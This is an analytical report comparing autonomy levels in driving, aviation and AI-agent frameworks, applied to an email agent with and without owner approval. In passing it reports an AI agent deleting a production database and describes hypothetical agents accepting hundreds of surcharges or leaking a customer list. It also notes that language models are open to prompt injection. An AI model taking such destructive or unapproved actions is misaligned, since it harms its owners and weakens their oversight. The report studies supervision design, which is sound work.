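Backups make some changes reversible, but they take up storage and don't include anything added since the last copy. Railway offers daily backups that it keeps for six days, so a customer who relies on these alone could lose up to a day's data and has less than a week to notice a problem. Some users have no backups. For example, denseflux, in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, was on a cheaper plan with backups disabled. Backups are also useless if the agent can delete them, and they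 can't undo a sent email or a leaked password.

### Many small changes

Suppose every incoming message still starts a run, as in set-up B, but the owner lets the agent accept supplier surcharges of up to $20 without asking. The permission seems harmless because she can cancel any surcharge the next day. While she is on holiday for two weeks, four hundred messages arrive, each with a $20 surcharge, and the agent accepts them all. The surcharges total $8,000, and by the time she returns, most of the deadlines for cancelling them have passed.

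Scope of effect counts repeats, so the agent's 400 surcharges of $20 gave it a scope of $8,000 over that fortnight. The surcharges were also harder to reverse together than separately, because even if the suppliers let her cancel late, 400 cancellations at five minutes each would take her 33 hours. A $200 cap on the total would have limited the loss to ten surcharges, but any later, legitimate ones would also have had to wait for her approval.

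MCAS had the same weakness. Pilots could reverse a single command with a switch, but they couldn't keep up with repeated commands while also dealing with the other effects of the faulty sensor.

### Rare actions that nobody can undo

Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample of about a million were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. It also warned that a single error in a rare, high-risk action can be significant.

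A simple calculation shows how such a small share could account for most of the harm. Suppose reversible and irreversible calls go wrong equally often, and a mistake in an irreversible call costs $r$ times as much. The irreversible calls then account for this share of the total loss:

$$\frac{0.008r}{0.008r + 0.992}.$$

Irreversible calls account for more than half of the loss once $r$, the harm from an irreversible mistake divided by the harm from a reversible one, exceeds 124. If undoing a bad file edit takes a minute of someone's time, an irreversible mistake reaches that point when its harm equals a little over two hours of that person's time. At $r = 1{,}000$, irreversible calls account for 89% of the loss. The value of $r$ is unknown, and agents may make fewer mistakes in irreversible calls if people supervise those calls more closely.

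The 0.8% figure may not apply to other kinds of work either. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where undoing a change is often easy. An agent that answers customers' email would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. Because Anthropic judged each call separately, it would also have missed harm that builds up over many calls, such as four hundred $20 surcharges that could each have counted as reversible.

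## Automation levels in driving and aviation

Long before AI agents existed, engineers usually used numbered levels to describe how much a machine does by itself. The best-known levels are for cars and come from J3016, a standard that SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an edition of the standard written with the International Organization for Standardization, sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 to 5.

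### Who does what at each driving level

The standard covers the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic. A feature's level depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to it, who takes over when the system can't continue, and whether the system works in all conditions or only some.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
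|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to drive | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control, which maintains a car's distance from the one in front, is Level 1 because the driver still steers. A system that also steers is Level 2. Its driver uses the wheel and pedals less but still has to watch the road and correct the system's mistakes.

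At Level 3 the driver can stop watching but must be ready to drive again. In one of the standard's examples, a feature that drives in freeway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it can't handle, so it alerts the driver and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the driver takes over. A Level 4 system can't depend on anyone responding. If something breaks, it has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself, for example on the shoulder. People often confused these two levels, and clarifying the difference was a main aim of the standard's 2021 edition, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

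Level 4 systems work only in certain conditions, such as one city centre in good weather. Level 5 systems can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

These answers could combine in $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ ways, not just six, because the system can control neither, one or both of steering and speed, and each of the other three columns has two possible answers. Most of the unused combinations make little sense, but real cars can fall between the rows. Some Level 2 cars brake to a stop if the driver gives no sign of paying attention. Such a car does part of the work of taking over even though it relies on the driver to watch the road, and its level doesn't reflect this.

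The manufacturer assigns the level, and no test can confirm it. If the driver of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the feature is still Level 3, because the level describes the role the driver should have. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver supervises it. Scope of effect, by contrast, depends on an agent's actual permissions rather than anyone's intentions.

### Choosing the trip

None of the levels covers the decision to make a trip. The standard excludes "trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints" from the driving task. In two of the standard's Level 5 examples, a person starts the trip. One vehicle drives itself "once programmed with a destination", and an owner sends another to the airport to pick up family members.

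A Level 5 car is still Level 5 if no person tells it when to leave or where to go. SAE International notes that fleets of taxis or delivery vehicles may automate the timing, the route and even the choice of destination, for purposes set by whoever dispatches them. One Level 5 car might wait for its owner to enter an address, while another reads her calendar and decides when to start and where to go to collect her from a meeting.

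The standard recommends against calling any of these systems "autonomous", partly on the grounds that even the most advanced ones obey their users' commands and don't govern themselves. That describes the car that waits for an address well, but it is less obviously true of the car that reads the calendar.

Who starts a manoeuvre during the trip doesn't affect the level either. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a review of published criticisms of J3016, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) point out that vehicle regulations are moving towards Level 2 systems that begin lane changes themselves. Level 2 also includes systems that change lanes only when the driver signals. Automatic emergency braking starts itself and acts without approval, yet a car with only that feature is Level 0. The standard leaves out systems that intervene only for a moment, because they don't change the driver's job.

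The driving automation levels don't cover approval. A Level 2 driver supervises by monitoring and interrupting, so the car keeps going if she does nothing. The levels do affect how easily a driver can interrupt. Up to Level 3, the system has to disengage immediately when the driver asks, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may wait, for instance until it has steered the car out of a fast, tightly spaced convoy.

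### Where a car may drive, and how much harm it can do

SAE uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a feature can work. The conditions can include places, road types, weather, speeds and times of day. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that drives only on one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

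Such limits can make a vehicle less dangerous, since a slow one does less damage, but the level doesn't measure the damage. If both vehicles can bring themselves to a safe stop, both are Level 4. Suppose the one on the base weighs 2 tonnes, and the truck weighs 36 tonnes and travels at 65 miles per hour. The energy of a moving vehicle is proportional to its mass times the square of its speed, so the truck has

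$$\frac{36 \times 65^2}{2 \times 25^2} \approx 122$$

times as much energy to release in a crash. The level also says nothing about how many vehicles are running the same software, which affects how far a single fault can spread.

SAE International acknowledges that a system's role and its operating conditions are separate, and that the standard "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels" for simplicity. A full description of a feature therefore needs both its level and its operating conditions, except at Levels 0 and 5, which are not limited to particular conditions.

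The owner of an email agent could also set operating conditions for it, such as working only on supplier mail and only during office hours. That would give it fewer occasions to do harm, but if its permissions let it write to anyone, it could still send her whole customer list to a stranger during those hours.

### A classification that people read as a ranking

Critics of J3016 usually say that it makes more automation look like progress towards a goal. Kim and colleagues cite Stayton and Stilgoe, who argued in 2020 that the levels imply that automation increases in a straight line, that it directly replaces human work and that more of it is better. Other critics object that six steps between a human driver and a machine leave little room for the two to work together.

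SAE defends the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are labels rather than ranks. A Level 4 feature isn't necessarily better or more sophisticated than a Level 3 one. The standard gives the example of driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks, which have been Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

The example shows that the levels don't rank technical difficulty, but they do have an order. From Level 1 to Level 4, each step gives the system another part of the driving, and Level 5 removes the limits on where the system can drive. The same standard describes the distinctions between levels as providing "a step-wise progression". Readers who see an order in the numbers are mistaken only if they assume that it also applies to safety or quality.

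Manufacturers encourage that mistake. The standard forbids fractional levels, but some suppliers advertise "Level 2+" systems, which are still Level 2. Kim and colleagues also found that the owner's manuals for six Level 2 systems didn't mention the levels at all and used brand names such as Autopilot and Super Cruise. Drivers may therefore see the levels in advertisements but not in the manual that explains what they have to do. Even specialists get the terms wrong. Kim and colleagues give lane-keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, although the standard excludes it because it intervenes only momentarily. They describe a system that keeps a car centred in its lane, which the standard calls by a different name.

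One proposal is to describe a system's capabilities and operating conditions separately from the responsibilities of the person using it. It comes partly from a workshop with seven European experts, so it is more a considered opinion than a tested design. For the public, it would replace the numbered levels with four named modes: manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. Dropping the numbers might help, but people could easily read the four names as a ranking too.

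The standard has changed in response to how people use it. It began as a shared technical vocabulary and came to cover human roles, according to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) replaces short names such as "partial" and "high" driving automation with descriptions of what the person must do. Level 3, for example, is now automated driving "with human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". The 2026 edition keeps the level numbers and states that it is not a safety standard.

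### Ten levels for undersea vehicles

Aviation's levels come from a different tradition, which began with research on underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people could remotely control these vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and operators on the surface had to cope with murky water and delayed signals, so giving the computer some of the work was an obvious solution.

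For example, an operator could teach a mechanical arm under development in their laboratory at MIT to remove a nut by recording a few positions and commands. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a turn and pulled. If it met enough resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm turned it again. If not, the arm moved on to the next part of the job. The operator started the sequence with one button, and could stop it with another or take over by pulling on the control stick.

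Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways to divide such work, which the table paraphrases.

| Level | What the computer does | What changes at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job after the person has made all the decisions | Help with deciding |
| 2 | Helps by working out the options | Help with deciding |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Help with deciding |
| 4 | Chooses an action, which the person may or may not carry out | Help with deciding |
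| 5 | Chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Chooses an action and tells the person in time to stop it | Veto |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Informing |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Informing |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it decides the person should know | Informing |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Starting and informing |

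Unlike the driving standard, this list has a level for approval. Set-up B, in which the owner approves each email, is at level 5. Switching to the ten-minute veto discussed earlier would move it to level 6. Set-up A would be at about level 8, because it sends replies without asking and the owner can see what it sent if she looks.

From level 7 to level 9, the computer's freedom to act stays the same and only its reporting changes. An owner can't correct a mistake they never hear about, but telling the owner about every deletion afterward doesn't limit what an agent can delete.

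A single list of levels causes the most trouble at level 10. Only there does the computer decide whether the job should be done, so the list places starting a task after every kind of freedom to act. OpenAI's Dots do not fit this order. The dot that noticed a cheaper television decided on its own that a refund was worth pursuing, which is part of level 10, but waited for approval before requesting it, which is level 5. Perhaps nobody needed a level for such a machine in 1978, when the operator pressed a button to start the arm.

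The list suits many cockpit systems. At level 4, for example, an airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and they usually fly the manoeuvre themselves. Airbus also offers a version, closer to level 7, in which the autopilot flies it. The pilots can still disconnect the autopilot, but the list does not cover interrupting an action that has already begun.

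Sheridan himself wrote in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

### A level for each function

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single list of automation levels with a separate scale for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. Each scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic. A radar display might be highly automatic in gathering and analysing data while leaving every decision to the air traffic controller.

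The functions partly match the dimensions used here.

| Function in the 2000 model | What the email agent does | Closest dimension here |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Searches the mailbox | Information gathering |
| Analysing information | Works out that an invoice is a duplicate | None |
| Selecting an action | Decides to dispute the invoice | Action autonomy |
| Carrying out the action | Sends the email | Action autonomy |

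In the automation model, acquiring information is measured by how much of the collecting a machine does, so it isn't quite the same as information gathering. The measure leaves out whether the machine is allowed to read private mail and whether a stranger wrote what it reads. Both matter more for a language model, which is open to prompt injection, than for a radar.

Analysis is not a separate dimension here because it depends mostly on the agent's capability. An owner can deny an agent access to the mailbox, but she can't easily let it read two messages and prevent it from detecting that they conflict.

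Approval comes between selecting an action and carrying it out, so it doesn't belong wholly to either function. Under the 2000 model, the two email set-ups would have the same levels for acquiring information, analysing it and carrying out the action, and A would have a higher level for selecting the action because it needs no approval. Those levels are correct, but the model doesn't record what starts each set-up. The paper also reprinted the ten-level list in a shorter form, which leaves out the 1978 wording about whether the job should be done at all. At its top level, the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

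Parasuraman and colleagues considered both the automation's reliability and the harm a wrong action could do when choosing a level of automation. Greater potential harm was a reason to choose a lower level, but it was not part of how the levels were defined. Two systems can therefore be rated as equally free to act even if one is far more dangerous.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since combined the two approaches. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, sets out three levels of AI, each with two parts.

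| EASA level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps to make decisions | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions while the person directs it and can override each decision | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the person steps in after an alert | Limited |
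| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The levels follow the order of the functions in the 2000 model up to level 2A. Every level after that covers both deciding and acting, and these levels differ in how much a person can still intervene. Level 3A resembles SAE's Level 3 because the person can look away until an alert comes.

EASA's levels describe who has authority over decisions, so they don't cover who initiates. An assistant that warns of bad weather ahead without being asked could be at level 1B, as could one that waits for the pilot to ask. EASA accounts for possible harm separately, by basing its requirements for developers on both the AI's level and how critical its function is to safety. A safety-critical system therefore needs rigorous testing even at a low level.

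### When machines choose the action

Splitting automation by function also lets researchers ask which function is riskiest to hand over. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later functions or did more of the work within one function.

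Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved performance when everything worked and also reduced workload, though less clearly. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and had a poorer grasp of what was going on. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. These harms were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. The analysis summarized effects by statistical significance, so it is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it is.

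If the finding applies to AI agents, requiring approval won't remove the problem. Set-up B is past the point where the damage tends to begin, because the agent chooses each reply and the owner only accepts or rejects it. She would stay better informed if the agent summarized the supplier's complaint and left her to decide what to do, but she would lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

Whether that benefit is worth having depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose more automation saves $s$ on each job that goes right and adds a loss of $L$ to each one that goes wrong, because the person is slower to notice and fix the problem. If a share $q$ of jobs go wrong, the extra automation is worthwhile when

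$$q < \frac{s}{s+L}.$$

If the agent saves the owner one minute per email and each failure takes her an extra 200 minutes, it has to get fewer than 1 in 201 emails wrong to save her time overall. At forty emails a day, that is about one failure a week. None of the level scales includes $q$, $s$ or $L$, so a designer can't decide how much to automate from a level alone.

Experiments differ on which kind of automation causes harm. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested intermediate levels, which researchers had proposed as a way to keep people involved. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. They benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but this also made it harder to recover from a failure. When the computer chose among the options, people had a lower workload and understood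 the situation better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that handing over the choice causes the harm.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation in a flying task with a version in which the computer found and identified a target but the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they made that decision. The paper concludes that pilots should keep final control over weapons. This result fits the meta-analysis better, but it comes from one experiment, and the monitoring task was only part of the pilots' work.

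### A dispute over realistic tests

Some researchers doubt that results like these apply outside the laboratory. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that David Kaber questioned the assumptions behind levels of automation in the opening article of a special issue of a journal on human decision-making. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism of the evidence and wanted research to move away from artificial tasks. They wrote that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex industrial processes, models of how people work with machines had shown "little utility in predicting performance outcomes".

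They then directly challenged the meta-analysis in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They didn't find the trade-off it predicts in a realistic process-control simulation, and they argued that the trade-off may not apply to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey replied the same year that this was not a proper test. They argued that Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen unsuitable automation, hadn't measured routine performance and had assessed operators' awareness badly. The study may also have been too small to detect an effect, and some of the operators' own ratings seemed to support the trade-off. Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis's results from the start, so they were defending their own finding, but their objections are specific enough to check. For instance, without a measure of routine performance, a study can't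 show whether people gained anything in exchange for doing worse after a failure.

The reply weakens the challenge, but it doesn't show that the trade-off exists in complex work. Wickens and colleagues themselves called for more research in such settings. Neither side's evidence closely matches the use of AI agents. Industrial operators have years of training and written procedures for failures, which most owners of an email agent lack. In that respect an owner is more like a laboratory volunteer. But she may use her agent for years, and laboratory tasks are too short to show how that affects her attention.

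### What AI agents can borrow

The most useful idea in these scales is to name each job and say who does it. A driver can act on "the system steers, the driver watches the road" but not on "Level 2". For set-up B, the equivalent would be "a supplier's message starts the agent, the agent reads the mailbox and drafts a reply, and the owner decides whether to send it".

The driving standard also assigns levels to individual features, not to whole cars. The same car can drive at Level 3 in a traffic jam, park itself at Level 4 and leave the rest of the trip to its driver. Assigning levels this narrowly is even more important for agents, because their settings can differ from one action to the next.

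Operating conditions are worth copying for AI agents if something enforces them. Under J3016, Level 3 and 4 features should prevent their own use outside their conditions. An email agent's harness or permissions could do this, but a sentence in its instructions couldn't. EASA's practice of judging possible harm separately from the AI's level would also work well for agents.

The numbers are less useful. Driving is one task with fairly stable parts, so a committee could decide who does each part and number the results. An agent might answer mail in the morning and edit a database in the afternoon. These jobs have different parts, and the same number could describe very different risks. The driving levels also don't cover what starts an agent or how much it can change.

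Taking over from an agent is also harder than taking over from a car. A driver who looks up can see the road, but an owner who interrupts an agent after its thirtieth email has to read the earlier ones to find out what it promised. A car that can't continue can usually stop at the side of the road, whereas an agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both unusable. Someone therefore has to decide before the run how the agent can stop safely.

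## Autonomy levels for AI agents

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several scales of autonomy for AI agents, most with five or six levels. The scales measure different things, so level 4 on one often doesn't resemble level 4 on another.

### What the user does

Feng and colleagues based their five levels on the user's role. To illustrate them, they imagine asking an agent at each level to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. The agent's model and tools also stay the same.

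| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work, and the agent helps with searches and summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential step |
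| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

In mid-2025, Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at level 1 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. Their only examples at level 5 were two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist.

Their definition of autonomy builds on one from robotics, where it usually means working without a human operator's supervision. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* calls this narrow compared with human autonomy, which originally meant living under one's own laws. The narrow definition may have been enough for robots that an operator switches on, but it leaves more out when incoming mail can start an agent.

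### What the AI does

In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) define six levels of autonomy by the AI's role. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people can. At level 0, a person works without AI. At level 1, the AI is a tool for mundane parts of a task, and at level 2 it is a consultant with a substantive role, "but only when invoked by a human". At level 3 it is an equal collaborator, at level 4 an expert that drives the interaction, and at level 5 a fully autonomous agent.

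The scale from Feng and colleagues also uses two of these names, in the opposite order. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI at level 2 that answers when someone calls on it, while Feng and colleagues use it for a user at level 3 whom the agent calls on.

Morris and colleagues argue that better models make higher levels of autonomy possible, but that those levels aren't always the right choice. For example, even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, someone learning to drive would still need a car they could drive by hand. Morris and colleagues associate level 5 with AI that outperforms at least 99% of skilled adults on most mental tasks, and they listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet possible. OpenAI's Dots now start work by themselves but wait for approval before some actions, so it isn't clear whether they belong at level 5.

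### What the model controls in the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels by how much control the model has over the software, and argues that risk rises with the level. At the first level, the program just displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses which tool to call and with what inputs. At the fourth, it also decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

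Claude Code routinely writes and runs code, so it seems to belong at the highest level even with its default settings, which require approval. The paper's text defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and an approval requirement might count as such a constraint. But the table of levels doesn't take approval into account.

It doesn't account for what triggers an agent either. Even the sample code for the top level begins with a user's request. In a separate table of features, Mitchell and colleagues list "proactivity", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the user didn't directly specify. So in their scheme, an agent's level doesn't determine how proactive it is.

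### Scales with several scores

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and call the four scores a system's agentic profile. They adapted their autonomy levels from the driving standard. Efficacy is how much the agent can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple goal to setting new ones, and generality is the range of tasks the agent can handle.

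| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score but differ in efficacy, because AlphaGo can only place stones on a board, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet can operate a web browser.

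The efficacy score is hard to apply to agents that work on computers because it depends on whether the agent acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly on the physical world. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, did none of these. Agents that only observe score 0 in all three settings, although reading can leak private data. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scoring as initial guidance and suggest that accounting for speed, scale and reversibility could improve it.

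Safin and Balta use two scores. They take their autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues and add five levels of agency:

1. The agent reasons about text that someone gives it.
2. It uses safe local tools.
3. It reads outside sources.
4. It makes changes that are cheap to undo.
5. It makes changes that are costly to undo.

One of their examples is an agent that sorts a public body's incoming documents and emails each to the responsible department. They put its emails at level 4, partly because the person who receives a misdirected document can correct the mistake. An email that accepts a supplier's price could be much more costly to undo, so an email tool can belong at level 4 or 5, depending on what it is used for.

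Objections to a single scale are older than these agents. In 2013, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues responded to a US Defense Science Board report on autonomy in military systems with *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. In the University of Colorado's list, the first two myths are that autonomy has one dimension and that it comes in clearly separated levels. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. Bradshaw's work on dimensions of autonomy goes back to at least 2004, when research groups were building systems with adjustable autonomy but using the same terms in different ways.

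### Where the two email set-ups belong

None of these researchers rated set-up A, which waits for a request but acts without approval, or set-up B, which starts without a request but needs approval to act. The ratings in the table therefore come from applying their published definitions.

| Scale | Set-up A | Set-up B | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 5, or 4 if it asks for help when stuck | 4, with some features of 1 | Ignores B's ability to start itself |
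| Morris and colleagues | 2 | 4 | Ranks B higher although it can't send anything alone |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent | Doesn't distinguish them |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy 4, other scores equal | Autonomy 3, other scores equal | Unclear how much starting counts |
| Safin and Balta | Autonomy 5, agency 5 | Autonomy 4, agency 4 or 5 | One approval can lower both scores |
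| Bradshaw and colleagues | Freer when acting | Freer when starting | Gives no overall order |

The scale from Morris and colleagues can put A, which can empty a mailbox unsupervised, two levels below B, which has to ask. A fits level 2 because it works only when a person invokes it. B fits level 4 because it picks up each message and proposes a reply, while the owner gives feedback. But one could also put A at level 5, since nobody guides it once it has started. A's level therefore depends on whether we look at how a run begins or at what happens next.

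A rates as more autonomous under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions. But one reason they give for ChatGPT-3.5's low autonomy score is that it needs a person to initiate tasks. By the same reasoning, A should score lower for waiting for a person to start it, and they don't say how much lower.

Safin and Balta's two scores, autonomy and agency, come closest to separating approval from scope of effect, but requiring B's approval can lower both. Requiring the owner's decision before an email goes out lowers autonomy. Holding the email as a draft until then also makes the agent's own action reversible, which lowers agency.

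Autonomy scales can even differ on whether asking for help makes an agent more or less autonomous. Shapira and colleagues use a scale that Mirsky published in 2025, on which an agent reaches level 3 only if it can recognize its limits and hand control to a person. They put their OpenClaw agents at level 2 because the agents didn't reliably recognize when to defer to their owners, even though the agents could run any command on their own machines. Teaching such an agent to ask for help at the right moments could raise its level on Mirsky's scale but lower it on Feng and colleagues' scale.

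### Who is the user if nobody asked?

Feng and colleagues define the user as the human or AI "who issues an initial request for the agent's services". In set-up A, the user is clearly the owner. In set-up B, the user could be the supplier, the owner or nobody, and B's autonomy level depends on which of these it is.

Suppose the user is the supplier, whose message starts the run. The supplier can't approve the reply, read the logs or switch the agent off, so they have less control than an observer at level 5. The owner makes forty decisions a day, but none counts as user involvement because she isn't the user.

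If the owner is the user, which is the most sensible reading, her rule has to count as a standing request, and B is at level 4. But a request she made in January then covers thousands of later runs, and we can no longer use the definition to identify what started any of them.

The third possibility is clearest when a timer starts the agent, since a timer is neither a human nor an AI. Without a user, there can be no user involvement, so the agent would count as fully autonomous even if someone approved everything it did. An agent that schedules its own next run might instead be its own user, because the definition allows agents to be users. At level 4, it could then approve its own actions.

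The lowest level has a related problem. Feng and colleagues say that the user must invoke a level 1 agent before it acts, but the agent in their example also makes unrequested suggestions. It watches what the user does, proposing searches when she opens a browser and offering code when she opens an editor. Feng and colleagues reconcile these suggestions with the invocation requirement by requiring her approval before the agent carries out any of them.

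In this report's terms, that agent partly controls its own start and reads a lot, but has low action autonomy. Set-up B has the same combination. It fits level 4 better only because it decides what each reply should say, whereas a level 1 agent leaves most of the planning to the user. Agents at both ends of the scale can therefore start unasked. At the high end, Feng and colleagues give the example of a calculator agent that runs continuously in the background.

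Level 1 may be defensible in the example because the user made a request at the beginning, so the agent's suggestions all serve a job she wanted done. But Feng and colleagues also count typing code as a way of summoning a copilot, and someone who is typing may not want any help.

A small change to the definition would fix most of this. The user could be defined as the person the agent works for and who can change its permissions, regardless of what started the run. The five levels would then describe how that person supervises the agent's work, which they already do well, and a separate entry would record what starts a run. The dot that noticed a cheaper television would be at level 4 for the refund, with a note that it can start tasks by itself.

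### The case for one number

A single scale is easy to communicate. An employee who wouldn't complete a long questionnaire about an agent can probably still say whether its user is an approver or an observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps companies sort their own agents by risk, adopts the levels from Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

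Rating autonomy with a single number also suits certification. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the nonprofit evaluator METR, certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level, and the outside body would run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if a change to the agent's tools or surroundings invalidated it.

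Other developers could use the certificates to decide which agents to combine. According to Feng and colleagues, a group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might hardly communicate and be difficult to steer.

Because a certificate gives an agent's maximum autonomy level, it may give little information about how people use the agent. If one setting turns off approval, the product might need a level 5 certificate, even for customers who never use that setting. Two agents with level 4 certificates could also differ in whether they wait for requests or work all night. But each certificate would already specify the model, tools and environment it covers, so adding what triggers the agent would be a modest extension.

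The best argument for using a single autonomy level is that the dimensions may be correlated in practice. A company that trusts an agent enough to stop approving its actions may also let the agent start itself and give it wider permissions. If most companies did this, a single level would lose little information.

To find out, researchers could take a representative sample of agents in use and score each one on the four dimensions used here. Different people should score each dimension, so that an agent's general reputation doesn't influence all four scores. If the scores have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation $r$, of zero or more, the best single score captures this share of the variation between agents:

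$$\frac{1 + 3r}{4}.$$

The share is 25% if the dimensions are unrelated, 40% if their correlation is 0.2, and 85% if it is 0.8. A share of 40% would be a poor basis for a single scale, but 85% would be good enough for many purposes.

The correlation would also have to hold after the scale is adopted. Developers who want a low rating have a reason to change only what the scale measures. If the scale counts approvals, they can add approvals while letting the agent start more often and do more.

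None of these proposals includes such a survey. Autonomy and efficacy tend to rise together in the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile, but they chose those systems as illustrations. Safin and Balta give a reason to expect the opposite. People catch fewer mistakes when an agent is more autonomous, so a careful designer will limit what such an agent can do. If designers do this, more autonomous agents will tend to have a narrower scope of effect, and a single score could hide large differences between agents.

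In their example of a document-sorting agent, a public body stopped requiring approval for most emails once the sorting was accurate enough, and sent only uncertain cases to an expert. The agent reached autonomy level 5 for routine documents and stayed at level 4 for the rest. Only the approval dimension changed. Incoming documents still started the agent at both levels, and the public body still blocked it from making unrelated changes.

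### The case for profiles, and what they cost

A profile records such differences without requiring a decision about how much each one matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that each of their scores also helps regulators with a different decision. For example, the autonomy score can help them decide how closely people should supervise an agent, and the efficacy score can help them decide what safety measures it needs.

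However, profiles often don't give a clear ranking of agents. One agent clearly ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Among the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated, only three of the six pairs have a clear order. For example, Waymo's car scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. If the four scores were unrelated and never tied, only one pair in eight would have a clear order on average. Anyone who needs a ranking still has to decide how much weight to give each dimension.

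Scoring agents on four dimensions with six levels each also produces $6^4 = 1{,}296$ possible profiles, far too many to write a separate rule for each. Three levels per dimension would still produce 81. Someone has to assign every score and keep it up to date, since adding a tool can change an agent's profile even if the model stays the same.

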